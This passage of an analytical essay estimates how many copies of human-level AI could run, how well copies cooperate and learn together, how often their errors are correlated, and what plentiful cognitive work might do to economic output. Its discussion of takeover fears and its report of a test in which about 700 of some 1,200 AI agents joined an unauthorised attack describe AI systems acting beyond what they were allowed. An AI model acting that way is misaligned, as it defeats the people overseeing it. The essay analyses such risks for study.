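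*Some price data show even faster falls.* *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites earlier work by Epoch AI in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, though more slowly for models that anyone can download. Epoch AI now considers those data poor evidence on this point, because they leave out reasoning models and developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests. It also says that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle, so the cost of reliable work may be falling more slowly than the cost of a good score.

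Another reply to Ord, *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, points out that people also charge more for longer jobs. If an agent charges $5 for an hour-long task and $40 for a day-long one, it is no less competitive on the longer task, because a human's bill rises in the same proportion. AI becomes less economical only if its cost rises relative to human wages. Ord's hourly figures already allow for this, but each describes a model at about the time of its release, so they miss any later fall in price.

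The two sides are partly talking about different dates. Ord's argument concerns the day a system first reaches human-level ability, and Epoch AI's concerns the years afterwards, so both could easily be right. The number of copies on the first day matters to somebody who fears a sudden takeover, but a ministry planning ten years of training courses should probably pay more attention to the fall in cost.

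### A running cost a hundred times higher

If each of Karnofsky's copies needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁴, his 300 million years of work become 3 million. With the same hundredfold increase in compute per copy, Steinhardt's 1.8 million years become 18,000, with a range of 4,000 to 100,000, and Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers become 70,000. An hour of GPT-5's work would then cost $100 to $1,000, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

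If each copy cost more than a human worker, the lower bound would still hold, since the owner of the training chips could run thousands of copies or more. But it would no longer support the claim that human-level AI would quickly rival humanity in numbers. Karnofsky expects the first copies to pay for more hardware out of their earnings, which these copies could not do in most jobs. A few might still earn enough as specialist lawyers, or in work so urgent that customers would accept the price.

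A few thousand copies could matter a great deal in a small field. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers produced recent progress in AI, and expects a similar number of human-level AI researchers to speed it up substantially. Steinhardt's reduced figure of 18,000 years of work falls within that range if the chips deliver it in about a year. The company would have to give up other uses of the chips, including experiments, but it might accept a high cost per hour if the copies helped it build a cheaper model.

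The reduction could also be more than a hundredfold. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing power per task can cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of three to ten. A developer might therefore train with less and rely on longer thinking, but it would then own fewer chips and need more of them for each copy. In the extreme case, with 10²⁸ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each copy, Karnofsky's 300 million years shrink to about 32,000. But developers can also use long reasoning to produce better training data. That takes more computing power in training but may produce a model that needs less thought per task, which would raise the ratio.

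If the cost of a given ability keeps falling by a factor of five to ten each year, a hundredfold cost handicap would disappear in two to three years. Ord sees an advantage in such a period, because policymakers could watch human-level AI at work and researchers could study its safety before it was cheap enough to transform society.

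## Whether copies work together better than people do

A thousand AI researchers who kept duplicating and misunderstanding one another's work might achieve less than fifty who worked well together. Estimates of how many copies could run don't account for this, because they count each copy as one more worker. They therefore understate what many copies could achieve if copies co-operate better than people do, and overstate it if copies co-operate worse.

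### Why large groups of people co-operate badly

Sotala takes his account of human co-operation from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups of rational, selfish people have trouble achieving even the goals they all share. The trouble arises with public goods, which are benefits that nobody can withhold from the rest of the group once they exist. One member's contribution hardly affects the result, and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this free riding.

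Suppose a thousand households live behind a flood wall. A day's work on the wall costs a household $200 in lost wages and prevents $5,000 of damage, spread evenly over the village. The village gains 25 times what the work costs, but the household that does it gets back only $5. If people think only of their own money, nobody repairs the wall. In a village of ten households, the same work would save each household $500, so even a selfish household would do it. In general, if a contribution costs c and brings a total benefit of b to a group of n members, a selfish member contributes only when b/n is greater than c.

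This is why small groups often have an advantage over large ones. Small groups also find it easier to enforce co-operation. A member with a large enough share of the benefit may do the work alone, as when a big company pays for lobbying that helps its whole industry while its smaller competitors pay nothing. The industry still lobbies less than would be in its interest.

Most people are less selfish than the households in this example, and organisations use contracts, bonuses and supervisors to discourage free riding. But these cost money, and a group whose members didn't need them could spend that money on something else.

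### Shared goals and shared weights

A copy that cared only about the total damage from floods would compare $5,000 with $200 and start work, however many other copies there were. Sotala suggests that digital minds might lack self-interest altogether, particularly if many copies of the same mind existed and losing one did not threaten their common purpose. Uploads might come to think this way too, if each found its own deletion acceptable as long as other copies survived.

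Having the same weights does not guarantee that copies will cooperate. Two copies of a thoroughly selfish person would fight over the last place in a lifeboat, because each would want to save itself. When a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that hold private information and act for different people. Some of these failures could not occur among agents that share a workspace. In other cases, an act that is loyal to one client fails another.

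*AGIs as collectives*, Ngo's essay on collective AGI (many generally capable AIs that work together), also distinguishes being identical from sharing a goal. In the essay, the AIs may start out identical, but each co-operates because its own incentives favour it. Agents with different weights can also share a goal, for instance when a company gives the same instructions to models from three developers. Whether AIs free ride therefore depends on their goals. Copying matters only because a developer who manages to give one AI an unselfish goal can then copy it.

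Good communication between copies depends more on shared weights than on shared goals. Sotala thinks many misunderstandings arise because people attach the same word to different concepts, as when an architect and a builder disagree about whether a house is "finished". Copies of one model would start with the same concepts. They might also exchange information much faster than people can talk or read. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. Another copy could in principle use these numbers directly, because they mean the same thing in both copies. The copies could understand each other without a common goal, but they would need some reason to believe what they received.

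Passing on skills requires even less agreement. Sotala imagines minds that package a skill as a module for others to load. A whole population might then depend on a few modules and learn very little for itself. The owner of a current model can install the same improved weights in two copies that work for rival companies, because the copies don't have to share a goal.

### How a million copies could learn at once

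Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 also includes an estimate of how fast copies could learn together. He credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Shared learning would go roughly as follows:

1. All the copies start with the same weights. Each does its own work and records what it did and how well it turned out.
2. For each record, a program calculates how to adjust every weight so that the model becomes more likely to do what worked and less likely to repeat what failed.
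3. A central server averages the adjustments from all the copies.
4. The server applies the average to the weights and sends the new weights to every copy, which then goes back to work.

Suppose one of the weights is 2.0, and three copies' experiences would change it by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The average is +0.1, so all three copies continue with a weight of 2.1, including the one whose own experience would have lowered it. Averaging keeps what the experiences have in common and cancels out much of the rest. It works only because the copies have the same weights, so each weight does the same job in every copy.

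Developers already do nearly the same calculation in ordinary training, where they divide the data among many chips and average the resulting adjustments. The batch size is the amount of data used for each averaged adjustment. Above a certain batch size, more data adds little, because the average is already accurate. Steinhardt noted that batch sizes in the millions were routine, and concluded that even a very large number of copies could learn in parallel without wasting much of their experience.

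Steinhardt then estimated that at least a million copies could learn at human speed at the same time. He first divided his 1.8 million years of work by the length of the training run, which gives at least 1.5 million copies if the run lasted no more than 1.2 years. He also made an estimate from ChatGPT's use in January 2023, when it had about 13 million daily active users. If each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, they received about 50,000 person-days of text a day. Steinhardt thought a twentyfold increase was fairly plausible, which would bring the total to a million person-days a day.

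A million copies that each work for a day gain a million days of experience, or about 2,740 years. Steinhardt rounds this down to 2,500 human-years of learning a day.

Measured by text alone, companies have probably passed this point already. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its traffic, ChatGPT writes as much in a day as about 22 million people could think in a day without sleeping. The experience Steinhardt had in mind therefore exists, but the copies benefit from it only if someone trains the model on it.

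Even then, a million copies working for one day would not learn everything that one worker learns over a long career. Suppose a million copies of an accounting system start work on a Monday. Each finds out how its client files receipts and makes a few beginner's mistakes, and by the evening the average of their adjustments may have corrected those mistakes very thoroughly. But no copy has drawn up accounts in January and learned in December that the auditors rejected them, let alone changed its approach and found out whether the new one worked. Lessons that build on each other have to come in order, and adding copies does not shorten the wait for each result.

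A million copies may still learn some things better on their first day than a person does in a career. If fraud turns up on one working day in 2,000, an accountant will come across it about five times in forty years, while a million copies doing the same job will see it about 500 times in a day. If they pooled what they learned, they would gain a lot of experience with rare events whose outcome is clear at once, but little with problems that take a year to emerge. Some lessons should not be shared with every copy. A client's habit of paying late is useful to the copy that works for that client, but it is irrelevant to most of the others and perhaps confidential.

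### Learning from use in 2026

Most AI systems do not learn in this way while people use them. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reported in November 2026 that current language models cannot learn from their own mistakes unless engineers intervene. The report was about Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees that had just raised $45 million. Its customers include companies that make AI tools for analysing contracts and valuing businesses. They connect a freely available model to their own software, collect data on how well the model does, and use Trajectory's platform to retrain it automatically.

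The closest thing to Steinhardt's picture is Tab, a model in Cursor's code editor that predicts what a programmer will type next and suggests it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject. According to Cursor, most other providers train on fixed data or pay people to label examples, and release a new model only every few months. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step.

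One version trained like this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mostly improved by making fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful to a programmer but far less than one would expect from centuries of practice.

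Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, on its interactions with users, and can produce a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of DS reports that in the company's test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Small gains could add up over many versions. But at five hours per version, the model can try something and build on the result only about five times a day, however many people use it. Shared learning therefore works in practice, at least in a field where users show within seconds or minutes whether they like the result. There is much less evidence that it can teach a model the judgement a professional acquires over years.

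### Why groups of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how well agents work together on a single task, using seven software frameworks that give agents separate roles and pass messages between them. In one framework, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company, including its chief executive. The groups failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Six experts read about 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and the team identified 14 kinds of failure. An OpenAI model then used this list to label 1,642 transcripts.

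Of the failures it found, 44.2% came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating steps or not recognising that they had finished. Another 23.5% came from poor checking. In one case, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that ran but did not follow the rules of chess. The remaining 32.3% came from poor co-ordination between agents. In one transcript, an agent trying to log in to a phone app had read that the username must be a phone number, but did not tell its supervising agent. The supervising agent had supplied an email address and never asked what was wrong, so the login kept failing.

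This is a problem for the idea that copies understand one another well, because each of these groups ran on a single model, such as GPT-4o. Copies with identical weights share a vocabulary and general knowledge, but not what each has just read. One agent still has to work out what another doesn't know, and Cemri and colleagues think models are poor at this partly because nobody trains them for it.

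Some of the co-ordination failures had little to do with groups, however. In the most common kind, 13.2% of all failures, an agent acted against its own reasoning, which could also happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information accounted for less than 1%. The failure rates also don't prove that one agent would have done better. Cemri and colleagues improved the groups without changing the model. Giving ChatDev's chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall purpose of the task raised it by 15.6%. Both changes would be familiar to a human manager. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that groups of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, but may do so more often.

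### When a group beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In the first kind of group, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a co-ordinating agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed. The fourth combined a co-ordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The groups and the single agent had the same tools and the same total budget for computation.

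The groups did best on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a group with a co-ordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative improvement of 80.8%. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies its operations. The groups did worst at planning in the computer game Minecraft, where every kind of group did worse than the single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and the agents that worked separately succeeded 17% of the time, a relative fall of 70%.

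In an example from Kim and colleagues, a single agent in the game makes a stone wall in three steps. It looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and makes the wall. A group with a co-ordinator sends one agent to research the recipe, another to check supplies that everyone can already see, and a third to make the wall. Only the third agent is necessary, and the messages between the agents use computation that the group needs for thinking.

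The other differences were smaller. The best kind of group beat a single agent by 9.2% at finding information on the web and by 5.6% at common office tasks, while all the groups did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software. Averaged across all groups and tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar result from Xu and colleagues, who found that one agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a group at much lower cost.

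Groups also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task, with the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable finding, and it held in 15 of the 16 cases they checked on the software and command-line tasks. But the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the study had only six sets of tasks. In their strictest test, the effect of adding agents no longer clearly depends on the difficulty of the task, although tasks that are easy for one agent still tend to be easy for groups.

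Groups needed more communication as they grew. Depending on the arrangement, they took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted the average number of turns with the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large group would multiply the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven, while groups running on the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at a smaller size.

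This formula is a poor guide to what a million copies could do. It comes from very small groups, and a company with a thousand employees doesn't expect each of them to talk to all the others. Kim and colleagues also fixed the total budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so adding agents left fewer tokens for each, whereas Karnofsky imagines an owner with enough chips to give every copy a full budget. And 4,800 tokens is less than a twentieth of what GPT-5 typically uses on an hour-long software task.

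The agents in these experiments communicated in words, so the high-bandwidth communication that Sotala had in mind remains largely untested. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents that exchanged their internal states directly might avoid some of the coordination overhead. Still, many groups did worse than a single agent, even though none of their members appeared to be lazy or disloyal. Much of the difficulty of working together evidently remains without free riding.

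### Fifty workflows and 700 agents

Much larger groups have worked together outside these experiments. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, reported that about 50 AI workflows under one engineer had ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or about a thousand lines a day for each workflow. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, owns Bun, so Sumner had an interest in a good result.

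Porting also suits a group unusually well. The old code shows what each new piece has to do, and an engineer can run both versions to see where they differ. In this respect, porting is much more like the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiments than the planning. But a defender of the argument from numbers would look for just this kind of large project that divides well, and one engineer could hardly have supervised fifty human programmers this closely while they rewrote half a million lines.

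In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined an unauthorised attack during a test. In 2022 Karnofsky had to assume that large numbers of agents could act together without permission, and this test indicates that they can. The other 500 or so agents did not join, which is a reason not to treat agents as if they had a single will.

### Whether copies make the same mistakes

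Large groups are valuable partly because their members catch one another's errors. If fifteen people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The benefit disappears if they are all wrong on the same questions.

AI models from different companies make the same mistakes surprisingly often. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but be less useful for correcting one another.

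*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in legal questions, where the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This may be partly because weaker models outvoted the best one. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so a reliable way to recognise correct answers would have helped far more than another vote.

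For numerical estimates, it is possible to calculate how much a larger group helps. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so even an unlimited number of members is worth no more than 1/ρ independent ones.

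*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured these correlations for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. A thousand forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, while a thousand people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about five. The AI group could still give the better forecast if each member were much more accurate than a person, but it would gain very little from its size.

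Those forecasts came from different models, and copies of a single model may have even more in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this by having models estimate quantities several times each. The variation between a model's answers to the same question was almost perfectly random, so averaging removed it. But the answers varied around a wrong value, and more attempts by the same model did not correct it. Averaging different models was not much better. On one set of questions, combining 15 models left their systematic error unchanged, although it would have fallen almost fourfold if their errors had been independent. Errors in the answer key explained only a small part of this. The models were small, so the numbers may differ for the best current systems.

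Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites evidence that agents in a debate can drift towards agreement and abandon a correct minority view. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models, and models from different companies. The mixed groups with a co-ordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups that used only the strong model. The mixed groups gained 2 points with debate, mostly because of the stronger member.

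Shared mistakes matter less when something other than another copy can check the work. A mathematician can run a proof through a checking program, and an engineer can test ported code, so it does no harm if 900 copies out of a thousand fail in the same way. An auditor has no such test for whether a company's estimate of its future losses is reasonable. A thousand copies could all overlook the same thing, and their agreement would still make the estimate look very well supported.

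Shared learning could make it harder for copies to catch each other's errors, because it sends the same adjustment to every copy and removes differences that might have exposed them. An owner who wanted copies to check each other's judgement might have to keep several versions and train each on different experience. Each version would then learn from only part of what the copies had seen.

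## How much more gets done when cognitive work is plentiful

Even if a million copies of an AI worked together perfectly, they could do only the parts of a job that software can do. A building firm might use them for its drawings, tenders and accounts, but it would still have to wait for the concrete to set. The firm's gain would depend less on how fast the copies worked than on how much of the job still required people, machines and waiting.

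### When only part of a job speeds up

Amdahl's law, which limits what a digital mind gains from extra processors, applies to any job of which only a part can go faster. If a fraction f of the work goes n times as fast, the whole job goes

1/((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast. In words, you add the time the slow part still takes to the time the fast part now takes, and divide the old total by the new one.

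Suppose a planning application takes the firm 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of it 1,000 times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other 10 hours remain, so the whole application goes about 10 times as fast. If AI can do 99 of the 100 hours, the application takes an hour and six minutes and goes about 91 times as fast.

Making AI faster soon adds little if people still have to do part of the work. A firm that hands over 90% of its work to AI running at 50 times human speed finishes 8.5 times as fast, and raising the AI's speed to 1,000 times only increases this to 9.9. Handing over 99% of the work at 50 times human speed would let the firm finish 34 times as fast. When estimating the impact of fast AI, it is therefore better to work out what it can't do before considering its speed.

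Amdahl's law concerns the time one job takes, but a society can also start more jobs. Whether this helps depends on what takes up the remaining hours. Waiting delays the effects of plentiful cognitive work, while a scarce resource limits how large they can be. If the firm spends its ten hours waiting for the neighbours to reply to a letter, it can submit a thousand applications and wait for all the replies at once. If the town's only planning officer has to spend ten hours on each application, the applications will form a queue. Drug trials involve both waiting and scarcity, since many can run side by side but they compete for patients and doctors.

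### The scarcest task limits output

Economists describe scarce resources with models in which tasks complement each other, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. For example, a restaurant that gets ten times as many recipes but keeps the same two cooks will serve hardly any more dinners.

A simple model has two inputs. A is the amount of cognitive work, and B is the amount of everything else, such as physical labour, machines, land and official approvals. Both start at 1. The number a is the share of spending that goes to cognitive work at the start. Output is

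1/(a/A + (1 − a)/B),

which also starts at 1. As long as B stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, with a in place of f and A in place of n.

If a is 0.5, doubling cognitive work raises output from 1 to 1.33, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82. With unlimited cognitive work, a/A falls to zero and output is 1/0.5, or 2, so most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. If a is 0.9, unlimited cognitive work multiplies output by 10.

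The result depends on a, on B staying the same, and on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this last property with the elasticity of substitution, here called e. When e is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the formula above it is 0.5. When e is 1 or more, unlimited cognitive work makes output unlimited too, because thinking can replace physical inputs indefinitely. For values between 0 and 1, unlimited cognitive work multiplies output by (1/(1 − a))^(e/(1 − e)), which gives these results:

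| Cognitive work's share of spending at the start | e = 0.25 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Two people could agree that AI will do a third of the economy's work for free, yet one might expect output to rise by 14% while the other expects it to more than triple.

### Small estimates and explosive ones

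Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a model of this kind to the US economy. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links" and set the elasticity at 0.3. In one exercise, AI does everything that a remote worker could do at a computer, with infinite productivity. About two-thirds of US output is paid to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for such tasks. Output then rises by 18%. (Their formula actually gives 19%.)

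This scenario assumes human-level AI in the remote-work sense, with more copies than anybody has forecast. On the same formula, doubling the supply of cognitive work would raise output by 14%, and multiplying it by ten would raise output by nearly the full 19%. Karnofsky's and Steinhardt's estimates of how much work AI could do differ by a factor of about 175, but if Jones and Tonetti are right, a finance ministry has little need to know which estimate is better.

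The exercise holds everything else constant, including the number of people who do other work, but displaced accountants could become builders or nurses. If all the remote workers moved and were as productive as the people already in those jobs, physical labour would double and the modelled gain would be about 48%. That scenario is too optimistic, but it shows how much the 18% estimate depends on assuming that nobody changes jobs.

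A small rise in output can also come with a large social change. In this exercise, cognitive work becomes free and the country becomes 18% richer, but the third of national income that used to pay remote workers goes to somebody else.

Jones and Tonetti also model what happens over time. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research. In one version, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American private business since 1950, by 3.6 percentage points a year. Annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some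 essential tasks always require people. Nobody expects infinite incomes, but the result shows how much depends on the last few tasks. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, unlimited output from the other 95% would multiply total output by only about 3.6.

The history behind the model also suggests that automating new tasks matters more than making machines better at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at their existing ones, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Because nobody kept records of which tasks machines did in which year, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic" measurement. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the 3.6 points could be as little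 as 0.1. The faster version also starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical trend. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gets a much smaller number for a different reason. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of tasks affected by the average saving on each to get the gain to the economy. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that 4.6% of US tasks would be affected within ten years, with an average productivity gain of about 14%. Total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, would then rise by about 0.66% over the decade.

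This result is small because Acemoglu expects AI to help a little with a few tasks; weak links have little to do with it. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. If AI did all remote work, a third of the economy, at half the present cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 17%, though the theorem is less accurate for changes this large. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a forecast of what AI tools will do in one decade, not evidence that human-level AI would have a small effect.

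Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for the opposite conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They think AI that can broadly substitute for human labour could plausibly make the economy grow ten times as fast. If growth rose from 3% to 30% a year, the economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

Erdil and Besiroglu mainly argue that AI able to do workers' jobs would let an economy build workers as well as machines. Without it, an economy can turn its output into more machines but not more workers, so each additional machine adds less than the last. With it, the economy could double both and produce about twice as much, and the extra workers would also come up with ideas that make everybody more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu add that an AI workforce could expand quickly and that automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply.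 They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find none decisive, but they also think nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

They assume more than human-level AI as defined by remote work, because software that can't lay a pipe does not broadly substitute for labour. Jones and Tonetti would agree that growth could explode if machines did everything. So whether AI that can do all remote work leads to explosive growth depends a great deal on how soon it helps people build machines that can do the rest.

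### Whether AI can widen the bottlenecks

In the simple model, B stayed at 1 however much cognitive work was available. Once cognitive work is unlimited, output equals B/(1 − a), so a 10% increase in B raises output by 10%. This gives anyone with spare copies a strong reason to use them to raise B. The copies could design a robot that lays bricks, plan a drug trial that needs half as many patients, or find a site where the ground needs no expensive foundations. If B grew by 1% a year without AI and 7% a year with it, output would double in about ten years instead of seventy.

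This is a good reply to the static exercise, but Jones and Tonetti's longer-run model already includes research that improves machines, so the remaining disagreement is about speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to Jones, cites a version of the paper in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Past growth rates can't settle this, because nobody has yet had an unlimited supply of skilled thinking to apply to a bottleneck. However, some bottlenecks exist because people want them. For example, a town that requires public hearings before anyone builds a factory may not want to shorten them.

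Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow adoption. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links may even speed up the risks of AI while slowing its benefits, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. So a low limit on economic gains in a model doesn't imply a low limit on damage.

### More code than releases

Software is the best place to look for these effects, because AI has already made one step, writing code, much easier. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records of the developers' activity and AI use to compare users of each tool with similar developers over time. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative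 effect rose to 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

Much less of the extra code reached people who might use it. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, slightly below the figure Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the economy.

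The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and a developer might take up an agent just as a busy project begins. An agent may also save its work more often than a person does, in which case the 180% overstates the extra coding. Some projects may not have reached a release yet, which would make the 30% too low.

As a rough illustration, we can put these numbers into the model, with commits as cognitive work and releases as output. If e is 0.25 and 2.8 times as many commits produce 1.3 times as many releases, then a is about 0.57, and unlimited commits would raise releases to only 33% above their original level. The estimate of e is for AI and human effort, not commits and releases, so it may not apply here. But the calculation suggests that programmers may already have most of the benefit they can get from more code alone.

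Human-level AI could also take over the other remote steps before a release, which would move them from B to A in the model. It could not give users more hours in the day, and the marketplace figures suggest that their attention may already be scarce.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

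The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure at April 2026 levels of use.

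Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A single before-and-after estimate gives an average increase of 42%, but two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started give 14% and 18%, and the 18% is not statistically significant. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, since it paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment. Even there, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

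He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target without getting more done. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't show how valuable the extra code was.

The bottleneck moved to review. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also wrote comments less often. AI had thus partly relieved the bottleneck, much as critics of the weak-link argument would expect.

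It is harder to tell whether the AI reviews were as good as the human ones they replaced. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A company can always remove a bottleneck by dropping the step that causes it, but the problems that step prevented may take years to appear.

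Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. But among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

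### Feedback in AI research

Research on AI itself is a special case, because better AI could help to produce still better AI. Even a modest gain could then grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or computing power. They conclude that this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

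1. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
2. The effect of capability on research is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single scale. Hardly any direct evidence exists, so they leave it open.
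3. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had that effect.

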